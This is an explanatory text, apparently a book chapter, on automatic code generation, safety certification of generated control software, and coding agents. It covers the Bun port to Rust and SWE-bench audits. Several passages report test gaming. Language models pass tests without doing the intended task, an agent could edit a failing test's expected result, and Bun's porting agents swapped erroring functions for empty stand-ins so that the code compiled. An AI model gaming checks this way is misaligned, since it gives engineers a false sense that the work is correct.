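GenProg kept whichever patches scored well, without any information about what a libtiff user wants from an image. When the set-up counted a crash as a pass, patches that crashed PHP scored as well as real repairs and were probably much easier to find. The robot in the maze blocked its neighbour because of the same kind of mistake, made in a logical formula instead of a test script. Language models can also find ways to pass tests without doing the intended task.

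A generator therefore needs a more thorough test suite than a human programmer does. A programmer who finds a faulty overflow check knows why the check is there and will correct it, even if no test requires the check. Qi and colleagues concluded that test suites good enough for people may not be good enough for automatic repair. At the least, the tests should compare the program's full output with the right answer, run on software that the patch can't change, and include cases where each safety check should trigger. Engineers can also keep some tests out of the search and use them only on its final result, so that a patch that merely fits the visible tests is more likely to fail.

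Better tests stopped GenProg from reporting wrong patches as repairs, but did not help it repair more defects. Rejecting wrong patches would still be an improvement for the pressure tank. If the search finds no patch, the engineer knows the valve is still faulty, whereas a patch that deletes the opening command and passes every test could go into service.

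## Control software generated from models, and how it is certified

Companies that build flight controls, train brakes and car engines usually want a more predictable generator than a search for repairs, which can return any change that passes the tests. Their engineers draw a diagram of the controller, simulate it together with the machine it will control, and have a tool translate the diagram into C. The engineer still chooses the method, as the Fortran programmer did, so the generator only has to translate. Safety standards determine how much evidence the engineer needs that the translation is right.

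Two widely used tools are Simulink, from the American company MathWorks, and SCADE, which grew out of French research on a programming language called Lustre. Simulink is common throughout engineering, especially in the car industry. SCADE has a smaller and stricter language, and Airbus has used it for flight controls.

### From a block diagram to C

In a block diagram, each block performs one operation and the lines carry values between blocks. Suppose the electronics of the tank's pressure sensor deliver a whole number, raw, from 0 to 4,000 for pressures from 0 to 16 bar. The readings jump about a little, so the controller averages each one with the previous smoothed value:

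| Block | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Scale | p = raw / 250 |
| Smooth | s = (p + old) / 2 |
| Delay | old = the value of s at the previous step |
| Compare | open = (s > 8) |

The controller does this every 100 milliseconds. If the pressure jumps from 6 bar to 9, s is 7.5 at the first step and 8.25 at the second, when the valve opens.

The tool first works out what type of number each line in the diagram carries. Here raw is a whole number, but p can have a fractional part. SCADE rejects a diagram that mixes the two without an explicit conversion, whereas Simulink lets a block inherit its output type from its input. If the Scale block does this and rounds down, the controller has the same whole-number fault as the Fortran program that used the variable N. Simulink can warn about lost precision, but only if the engineer has left that warning on.

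The tool also checks how often each block runs. If another part of the controller runs every 20 milliseconds, the diagram needs a rule for what to do between readings, such as using the latest one. SCADE will not compile a diagram that lacks the rule. Simulink reports the mismatch or inserts a block to handle it, depending on the settings. These checks cover only the timing drawn in the diagram. Engineers must check separately whether the processor can finish each step in time, either by measuring it or by analysing the longest path through the code.

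Next, the tool orders the blocks by their dependencies, much as the MODEL compiler did with equations. Smooth and Delay each need the other's value, so the diagram contains a loop. The loop is harmless because old is already known when the step begins. If the engineer forgets the delay, the formula becomes s = (p + s) / 2. SCADE rejects this, and Simulink won't generate code from it, though it may solve the equation during a simulation. The only solution is s = p, so the simulated controller would run without smoothing anything.

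The delay also needs a starting value. SCADE checks that there is one, but it can't check whether the value suits the tank. If the engineer leaves it at 0 and the controller restarts when the pressure is 9 bar, the first four values of s are 4.5, 6.75, 7.875 and 8.4375. The valve therefore opens three steps late, even though the diagram passes every check on types, timing and order.

Finally, the tool writes the C, which amounts to this:

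    void step(void) {
        p = raw / 250.0;
        s = 0.5 * (p + old);
        open = (s > 8.0);
        old = s;
    }

A faulty generator could produce wrong code here even from a correct diagram. If it wrote 250 instead of 250.0, C would divide whole numbers and discard the remainder. If it put the comparison before the smoothing, the valve would always act on the previous step's value. To catch such faults, engineers run the simulated diagram and the compiled code on the same inputs and compare the results, which is called back-to-back testing. A slow rise in pressure would expose the first fault, and a sudden jump would expose the second. Neither test would reveal the bad starting value, because the diagram and the code share it.

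### The B method on Paris Métro line 14

Back-to-back tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. The B method, which dates from the late 1980s, uses proof instead. An engineer writes a specification in logic and set theory, then replaces it with increasingly concrete versions, called refinements. For each refinement, a tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true for the new version to satisfy the previous one. The last version contains only simple constructs such as assignments and loops, and a translator turns it into a language such as Ada.

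If the tank had three sensors, the specification could require the valve to be open exactly when some reading is above 2,000, which is 8 bar. The first refinement compares the highest reading with 2,000, and a proof obligation requires these two conditions to be equivalent. The second refinement finds the highest reading with a loop:

    highest = reading(1)
    for k = 2 to 3:
        if reading(k) > highest: highest = reading(k)
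    open = (highest > 2000)

Here the engineer has to prove that after each pass, the variable `highest` holds the largest of the first `k` readings. If the loop stopped at 2 by mistake, the last proof obligation would be to show that the largest of the first two readings is always the largest of all three. That is false, so the proof would fail. A test suite in which the third sensor never had the highest reading would miss the mistake. Manna and Waldinger had wanted the prover to find the program. In B, a person writes each version and the machine checks it, which is easier than finding it.

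Line 14, also known as Météor, opened in 1998 as the first driverless line of the Paris Métro. Matra Transport International developed its safety-critical software with B for RATP, the city's transport operator. The engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada, so the method did not reduce the number of lines they had to write.

Most of the proofs were automatic. Mentre (2014), in the mailing list post *Scalability of Formal Methods*, said that such projects left no obligations unproved. Skilled engineers guided the prover through the other 3.3% to 8.1%, or 1,400 to 2,200 proofs. The lower share is for the software of a shuttle line at Roissy airport, so the higher one is probably for line 14. For Roissy, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* gives 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 obligations, with 4.6 person-months spent on the guided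 proofs. The vendor CLEARSY's account of the same line, *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*, gives 62,056 proofs for 186,440 lines of safety-critical Ada in one part of the system. Both counts work out to about one proof for every three or four lines.

On New York's Canarsie subway line, whose on-board safety software was larger than all of line 14's, formalising the requirements took 28 person-months, while refinement, guided proof and functional testing took nine each. More than half of this effort went into stating what the software should do, and proof cannot show whether that statement meets the needs of a railway.

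The makers of the B tools report that nobody found a bug in line 14's proved software, in testing or in service, after the proofs were complete. In April 1998, before the line opened, an RATP manager said "the software was almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) repeats this quotation and claims over 25 years of reliability. CLEARSY sells the main B tool, Atelier B, so this isn't independent evidence, and "almost perfect" leaves room for a few faults. Still, a serious fault on a busy driverless line would have been hard to hide for so long.

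The developers did not rely only on the proofs, which covered the B text. RATP ran its own tests and checked properties the software had to satisfy. The trains and trackside equipment used a Vital Coded Processor, which attaches a check code to each value and compares these codes with ones calculated in advance. A mismatch while the system is running can reveal a hardware fault or an error introduced when the Ada was compiled.

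### What tool qualification saves

Aircraft makers have to convince a regulator, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that their software is safe enough. They normally do so by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. The committee revised the previous version partly to give clear guidance on model-based development, and aimed to do so "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012).

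The standard's levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that can't affect safety. At Level A, a project must trace requirements through the design and code to the tests. Its tests must also show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome.

Code generators and compilers are development tools, which means that they can introduce errors into the airborne software. As *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains, an organisation that wants to rely on such a tool without fully verifying its output must qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330. The demands range from tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1), the strictest, to TQL-5:

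| Software level | Code generator | Checking tool that also replaces other checks | Ordinary checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A checking tool gets a less strict level because it can miss an existing error but cannot introduce one. At TQL-1, a tool's developer needs requirements, design records, reviews and tests for the tool that are about as strict as those for Level A software. The evidence applies to one version of the tool used in a stated way, so each project has to show that its own use matches.

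Suppose the pressure controller were Level A software regulating an aircraft's cabin instead of a tank. With SCADE's generator, which has qualification evidence for this level, engineers could skip most of the work of checking the C code against the diagram. They would still have to check the diagram against the requirements and test the compiled program on the aircraft's computer. Qualification would not help with the starting value of 0, because even a perfect generator would copy it from the diagram into the C code.

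If the generator is unqualified, the project has to treat the C code it produces as if a person had written it. Engineers review the code, test it against the requirements and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise it. Aircraft projects likewise seldom qualify their compilers. They test the compiled program instead, and at Level A they also have to examine any machine code they can't trace to the source.

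Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a tool needs no qualification if later checks are very likely to catch its mistakes. Otherwise the project has to build confidence in the tool, for example by testing it or by evaluating how its maker developed it. A plant like the tank's would use a standard derived from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems. IEC 61508 classes tools by what they can affect. A code generator belongs to the strictest class, T3, because its output ends up in the running program. The project needs evidence that the generator conforms to its documentation or, failing that, other measures to control its faults. All three standards let engineers use a generator they don't trust if they check its output thoroughly enough.

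### How often translators make mistakes

This caution about translators is justified. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the versions and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different result from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug.

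In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers, and GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler crashed on at least one valid program and generated wrong code for at least one. Wrong code is more dangerous than a crash because the programmer gets no warning.

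These figures don't show how likely a compiler is to introduce a bug into a particular controller. Csmith produces strange combinations of features, while generated control code is mostly short, plain arithmetic. The risk for the pressure controller's four assignments is probably small, but testing the compiled program on its real processor is still a sensible precaution. The tools that check code can be faulty too. Frama-C analyses C programs without running them, and its *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) reports that Csmith can expose bugs in such analysers.

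One way to avoid compiler bugs is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, developed at the French research institute Inria, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the C program allows. Csmith, a testing tool, had found wrong code in every compiler it tested. John Regehr, one of its developers, recalled that his group found some problems in CompCert, but no code-generation bugs in the latest version when they finished their paper.

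As Regehr points out, confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right. One early problem arose because the description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the proof did not fully apply to the real processor. CompCert also starts from C, so if a generator wrote 250 by mistake in the C code, CompCert would faithfully compile the error.

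Random testing has also found faults in Simulink itself, earlier in the toolchain. Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington built SLforge, which generates random Simulink diagrams and runs them in different simulation modes that should give the same results. MathWorks confirmed several of the bugs it exposed. Simulink is harder to test than a C compiler in one respect, because it has no complete public definition of what every diagram means. If two modes give different results, the researchers may need MathWorks to tell them which is right.

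### Checking each translation

Proving a whole compiler or generator correct takes years, and its makers have to repair the proof whenever they change the tool. In 1998 Amir Pnueli and two colleagues proposed translation validation as an alternative. A separate tool, the validator, compares each generated program with the diagram or source it came from and tries to prove that the two behave the same way. Bugs in the generator are acceptable as long as they don't affect the program being checked.

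Suppose a generator replaces the comparison (p + old) / 2 > 8 in the pressure controller with p + old > 16 to avoid a division. The validator treats both versions as formulas and proves that, for every p and old, they give the same answer and store the same value for the next step. If both versions start with the same stored value, they will therefore agree at every step.

If the generator had written 250 instead of 250.0, the proof would fail, and the validator could produce a counterexample. With raw at 2,225 and old at 7.9, the diagram gives an average of 8.4 and opens the valve, but the C code gives 7.95 and keeps it shut.

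A validator may fail to prove that a correct program is correct, especially after the generator has rearranged it heavily, and an engineer then has to investigate. Engineers also have to trust the validator, but that is easier than trusting the generator because checking an answer usually takes a simpler program than producing one. Under DO-178C, a validator that justifies skipping other checks at Level A would need only TQL-4, while the generator would need the stricter TQL-1. MathWorks sells a tool of this kind, Simulink Code Inspector, which compares generated C with its diagram. In some steps of CompCert, a proved validator checks the results of unproved code.

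### Certifying code written by a language model

A language model that writes C for an aircraft can introduce errors into the code, so it would count as a development tool under DO-178C. At Level A, a project could skip verifying the language model's output only if it qualified the model at TQL-1.

There is no accepted way to qualify AI tools. In the talk *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the embedded-software company Wind River, argued that these tools fit poorly with qualification because their results are probabilistic, while qualification calls for predictable ones. He also asked how the AI was trained and whether anyone can estimate its error rates or explain its decisions. He concluded that a human has to stay in the loop until the standard changes.

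Randomness is probably the easier part of the problem, because a company could freeze a model's version and settings so that the same prompt nearly always gives the same program. But to qualify a generator, its developer has to state the correct output for each permitted input and test the tool against it. This is possible for SCADE because every legal diagram has a defined meaning. An English prompt usually doesn't, which leaves the developer without a definite standard for testing the model.

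The project can instead verify everything the model writes. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stated that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. It added that an organisation relying on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA's position is not a binding rule, but it is close to how DO-178C already treats an ordinary generator. ISO 26262 similarly requires no qualification for a tool if later checks are very likely to catch its mistakes.

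Independence matters here because a tool that derives requirements from code can copy the code's faults into them. Charrier's examples of useful AI tools include one that works out the intended function of existing code and writes the requirements for it. If the code contains the whole-number fault, the tool may write a requirement to open the valve when the pressure, rounded down, is above 8. If another model then generates tests from that requirement, the requirement, code and tests all agree, and the valve stays shut at 8.9 bar. The requirements have to come from what the tank needs, and at least some of the tests have to come from someone who has not assumed the code is correct. EASA also cautions that placing a human in the loop is not enough.

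Most of the new aviation guidance covers AI that works as part of an aircraft or helps to operate it, rather than AI that writes control software. The rules EASA proposed in November 2025 concern AI trustworthiness in general. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and the comments were still awaiting responses. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation with no human present. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) is writing guidelines, ED-324/ARP6983, for aircraft systems implemented with machine learning. A C controller written by a language model contains no machine learning once it is on the aircraft, so guidelines for learned components would not settle how to certify it.

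Standards for AI tools are less advanced. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* listed AI-based tools as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix is the closest match to the problem. The same slides give the end of 2026 as the publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, half a year later than in the committee's August 2025 plan.

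In the United States, the FAA's 2024 AI roadmap calls for working within existing safety requirements and treating AI as a tool, with clear responsibility for its use. In June 2025, the agency listed a possible revision of its circular on airborne software, which it linked to a document on commercial and open-source software rather than one on AI tools (FAA, 2025). JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026), a consultancy's comment on an aircraft designed with the help of AI, found no FAA rule or circular that covered such a design. The consultancy expected the FAA to treat the AI's output as design data that must meet existing requirements. If the FAA takes the same view of software, code from a language model will be allowed if it meets the same requirements as other code.

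Verifying everything removes much of the saving, because at Level A the checks can cost far more than writing the code. A project could instead use the language model to draft the SCADE diagram and leave the C to the qualified generator. The generator's qualification would still count, because it covers the translation from diagram to C, regardless of who drew the diagram. SCADE would automatically reject mixed types, missing timing rules and circular calculations, but engineers would still have to review the four-block diagram and notice that the delay starts at 0.

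## How language models and coding agents write programs

A language model's developers train it to predict text, and it writes a program by predicting the program's text, one small piece at a time. Nobody writes rules for it like those in SCADE's generator, which turns each block of a diagram into C by a fixed rule that its makers wrote and tested.

### Training on text, code and test results

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer words or symbols such as ">". The model uses the tokens so far to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of existing text, so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. If the text includes a lot of code, the model learns what usually follows a comment such as "add up the prices".

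OpenAI's Codex was an early model of this kind (OpenAI later reused the name for a coding agent). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex by further training GPT-3, a general language model, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of small programming problems, while a general model of the same size solved none.

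GitHub contains plenty of faulty code, and a model trained on it is more likely to write code that is common, whether or not it is correct. When Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on functions known to work, its score rose to 37.7%.

Developers now usually add two more stages. In the first, they train the model on requests paired with good answers. Without this training, a model given "Write a program to control a relief valve" might continue with another exercise, as a textbook would. In the second, the model writes many programs for each task, a computer runs them against tests, and training makes programs like the successful ones more probable. GenProg also kept whatever passed its tests, but its tests affected only one patch. Because the test results in this second stage change the model, a weak test suite can affect programs that were never run against it.

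### Sampling one token at a time

To generate a program, the computer picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature T, the computer raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose the program so far ends with "if pressure >" and the model gives only three tokens any real chance:

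| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| limit | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 19% |

If the computer picks "limit", later tokens have to fit that choice, so the program will probably define "limit" somewhere. If it picks "10", the valve opens 2 bar too late. The program still runs, and sampling does not reveal the error.

A low temperature is better when the user wants one program, and a higher one when the user can try many and keep any that works. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

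### Estimating pass@k

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote by hand so that the answers would not already be in the training data. Each problem gives the name and description of a function, and the model writes the rest. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Comparing the program's text with a reference solution would have been misleading because very different programs can do the same job.

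Because the output is random, one attempt says little about a model. Researchers therefore estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes the tests. They generate n programs for a problem, count the number c that pass, and calculate:

    pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failing ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that all k fail. For example, if 3 of 10 programs pass and the user tries 2, there are 45 possible pairs, and 21 of them contain only failing programs. So pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Researchers average the results over all the problems in a benchmark.

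A simpler calculation uses the 70% failure rate directly and gives 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. This is too low on average because it allows the user to draw the same failing program twice. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) gives the right formula but defines c as the number of correct programs among the k selected, when it should be the number among all n. The survey correctly warns that the measure depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

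Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred (pass@100). Its chance of success on a single attempt varied widely between problems. It was 90% for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, but only 0.5% for one that reverses a simple scrambling of text. At 0.5%, a hundred attempts would give about a 39% chance of at least one success.

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the hundred programs works. With the version trained on working functions, Chen and colleagues solved 77.5% of the problems when they chose a program that passed the tests, but 44.5% when they chose the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. The model had often written a correct program but given an incorrect one a higher average log-probability.

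### Reading, editing, running and repairing

Unlike Codex, which only generated a function, a coding agent can also receive the results of running its program. The language model's output can include requests to read a file, change some lines or run a command. An ordinary program carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates the next request. Simon's Heuristic Compiler had a similar loop, though it compared descriptions of memory cells and never ran the code.

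Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make the tank's controller, written in Python, open the valve above 8 bar:

1. The agent reads the project's files and finds that the sensor delivers a whole number from 0 to 4,000, with 250 units to the bar.
2. It edits the controller to calculate the pressure as `raw // 250` and open the valve if the result is greater than 8. In Python, `//` rounds the result of a division down.
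3. It runs the tests. One of them sets the sensor to 2,125, which is 8.5 bar, and fails because the valve stays shut.
4. The error message is now part of the model's input. The agent replaces `//` with `/`, runs the tests again and stops when they all pass.

If the tests had used only whole numbers of bars, the agent would have stopped at step 3 with the fault still in the program. An agent allowed to edit the tests could also make the failing test pass by changing its expected result.

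The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a large project the agent has to choose which files to read and can miss one that matters. The agent also runs code before anyone has read it. Chen and colleagues used a sandbox to run the programs Codex wrote. A sandbox is an isolated environment designed to keep programs from changing the host computer or reaching the network. Agents need at least as much isolation, because they also issue commands.

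### Writing the specification file first

A short request leaves many decisions open, and an agent can make dozens of them before anyone looks at the code. Many developers therefore have the agent write a specification file first, which they correct before it generates the program. Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, both released in 2025, organise the work this way, with files for the requirements, the technical plan and the task list.

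For the pressure controller, the file might contain two requirements: the valve opens when the smoothed pressure is above 8 bar, and after a restart the smoothed value equals the first reading. The second requirement would prevent the fault in the block diagram, where the delay started at 0. An engineer is also more likely to notice that this requirement is missing from a page of English than to spot the wrong starting value in the code. Such a file is a practical way to show users a generator's assumptions, as Rich and Waters wanted.

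Most of these files fall short of their name because much of the English in them is too imprecise to check a program against. The MODEL compiler had to implement every equation it accepted, but a language model generates code from the file as it would from any other text, so it can overlook a sentence. The file helps most when the engineer also turns each sentence into a test.

### Informal input and no fixed rules

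One HumanEval problem is to find the sum of "all of the odd elements that are in even positions" in a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12 if positions are counted from 0, as they usually are in Python, and 1 if they are counted from 1. The problem includes 12 as the expected answer, which shows that counting starts at 0. A user who leaves out the example may get either program. With Fortran or SCADE, the rules of the language determine what the input means.

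A language model can also produce different programs from the same prompt. People normally keep the generated program, because if they ran the prompt again they might have to check a different one. With a compiler, they keep the source and can regenerate the machine code whenever they like.

Each step in one of Manna and Waldinger's derivations preserves the meaning of the specification, and a compiler's steps are supposed to preserve the meaning of the source code. A language model writes a program by predicting tokens, and no rule makes those predictions preserve the meaning of the requirements. Arnania and colleagues therefore describe the change from proof-based generators to language models as a move from provably correct programs to probabilistic solutions.

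A language model also has no stated scope. The Pennsylvania processor accepted only one input file and one output file, and a synthesis tool reports that the clairvoyant valve is impossible. A language model may report this too, but it may instead write a convincing program that can't do what the user asked. The lack of a limit also makes these models very useful, since nobody has to build a new generator for each kind of program.

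### Half a million lines of Bun in 11 days

Each HumanEval problem required a single function, often only a few lines long. Five years later, Jarred Sumner used coding agents to translate a whole system. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved Bun, a toolkit he created for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was describing his employer's product.

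He wanted to prevent recurring bugs in which Bun used memory it had already released, released it twice or never released it. In Zig, programmers have to write clean-up code wherever it is needed. Rust does most of this clean-up automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and the model wrote the results into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a second file. He read both files and tried the method on three source files before starting on all 1,448. This was a form of specification-first work, though the two files mostly described how to translate, and the old program served as the specification of what Bun should do.

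At its peak, the project had about 64 agents working at once and producing 1,300 lines of code a minute. One agent wrote each piece, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The first complete version did not work at all. After the team split it into parts that could compile separately, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list.

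When Sumner told the agents to get every part to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. These compiled, much as GenProg's deletions passed its tests. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and he says the problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but nobody ran that comparison. The job also suited agents unusually well, because they could work out almost everything the new program should do from the old one. The result is much weaker evidence of how quickly agents could build a system of this size from a short request.

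### How Sumner checked the port

Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on both versions. On one Linux system, it had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Before Sumner merged the new code into the main project, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He confirmed that the tests were really running and reports that the agents did not skip or delete any.

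The reviewing agents caught some faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later, but Rust would have released the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used that memory and released it a second time. Sumner also compared much of the Rust code with the Zig by hand, but he does not claim to have read all of the million or so lines he merged.

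Sumner lists 19 known errors that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Bun's Zig code had a command inside a check called `assert`, and Zig runs such a command in every version of the program. The agents translated the check as `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes, along with the command inside it, from the version that users receive. As a result, pages under development sometimes failed to reload after a change. A translator built on the two languages' definitions would have had to account for that difference.

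In another case, an agent left in a placeholder value of 64, marked as such in a comment, where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. Neither the tests nor the reviewing agents had detected the fault.

Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be enough for a million lines of unreviewed code. He is right that passing the suite could not show that the port was free of errors, as the 19 faults confirm. But the suite was needed only to detect changes in behaviour, which is easier, and an old bug that survived translation was no worse than before. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, because agents reviewed the code, although agents based on the same model may miss the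 same errors, so two of them are not as good as two independent reviewers.

After the merge, Sumner's team also ran automated security reviews and fed generated inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files, 100 billion times. This led to about 15 fixes.

Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. In July, the software developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, so Anthropic was already shipping the port to users. The database company Prisma tested a known memory leak on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, whereas the new version's peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. These results show that the port works in demanding use, but they don't establish how many faults remain.

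The first stable release in Rust came on 20 August, and *Bun 1.4* (2026) says it fixed over 2,900 issues. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) announced fixes for another 202. These counts don't show how many of the issues the translation caused, so they don't measure its quality.

### How much new code AI writes

In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code and that its engineers then reviewed it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reported that the figure had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. In May 2026, Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* reported that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had put his company's share at "90%-plus" in a podcast interview.

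Both companies reported their own figures, and both sell AI coding tools. The two figures also measure different things, and other published figures differ further. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, gives Microsoft's and Snap's figures. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools.

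| Source of the figure | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code, approved by engineers |
| Anthropic's finance chief, 2026 | Over 90% | "Its code", with no further definition |
| Snap, April 2026 | At least 65% | New code |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects |
| Sonar's respondents, for 2025 | 42% | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted |

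An engineer who rewrites half of a function written by an agent could reasonably count it as AI-generated, AI-assisted or neither. Employers can also push up the reported share of AI-written code. Jacobs reports that Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, and that Meta's target for some teams in the first half of 2026 was for 65% of engineers to use AI to write more than three-quarters of their committed code.

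In late October 2026, EconoTimes still gave 75% as Google's figure. In the company's newest claim, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used the new model Gemini 4 Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. These figures would be more useful than a share of lines if Google also published how it counted the errors and what it compared them with.

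Language models make some of the decisions in writing a program, but the percentage of code they write doesn't measure how many. The Fortran compiler also generated code, in the form of machine instructions, but the programmer still chose every statement.

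## Errors and security flaws in code written by language models

Judging the quality of AI-written code requires checking separately whether the program passes its tests, whether it does what the user asked, and whether it is secure. The share of code that AI writes does not measure any of these.

A program can pass its tests and still contain errors and security flaws. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent for a web page where operators can change the pressure at which a tank's valve opens. The program passes tests that log in, enter 7 and check that the valve now opens above 7 bar. But if an operator enters 7.5, the program drops the fraction, which isn't what the engineer wanted. It also accepts a new limit from anyone who sends a request to the right address, even without logging in, so an attacker could set the limit to 100 bar. Programmers call a fault that an attacker can exploit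 a vulnerability. Ordinary tests seldom expose vulnerabilities because they check that the program works when used as intended.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence on whether agents' code passes its tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark published in 2023. For each problem, the agent receives a report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the code from before a person fixed it. The agent writes a patch without seeing the tests. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check the repair, while tests that passed both before and after check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed sound, naming this set SWE-bench Verified.

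Many of the 500 were not sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
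| Tests check features that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One coding problem comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name. A correct patch that uses another name fails before the tests check anything.

Faults like this make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI may still have undercounted, because it audited only problems that were difficult for o3. Weak tests make a problem easier, so most problems with weak tests would be among the 362 it didn't audit.

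A high score could also come partly from a model having seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't clearly specified in the description. The model's written reasoning includes the fact that the web framework Django added this parameter in about version 4.1, so it was using something it had learned in training. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some descriptions or human fixes, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

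### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

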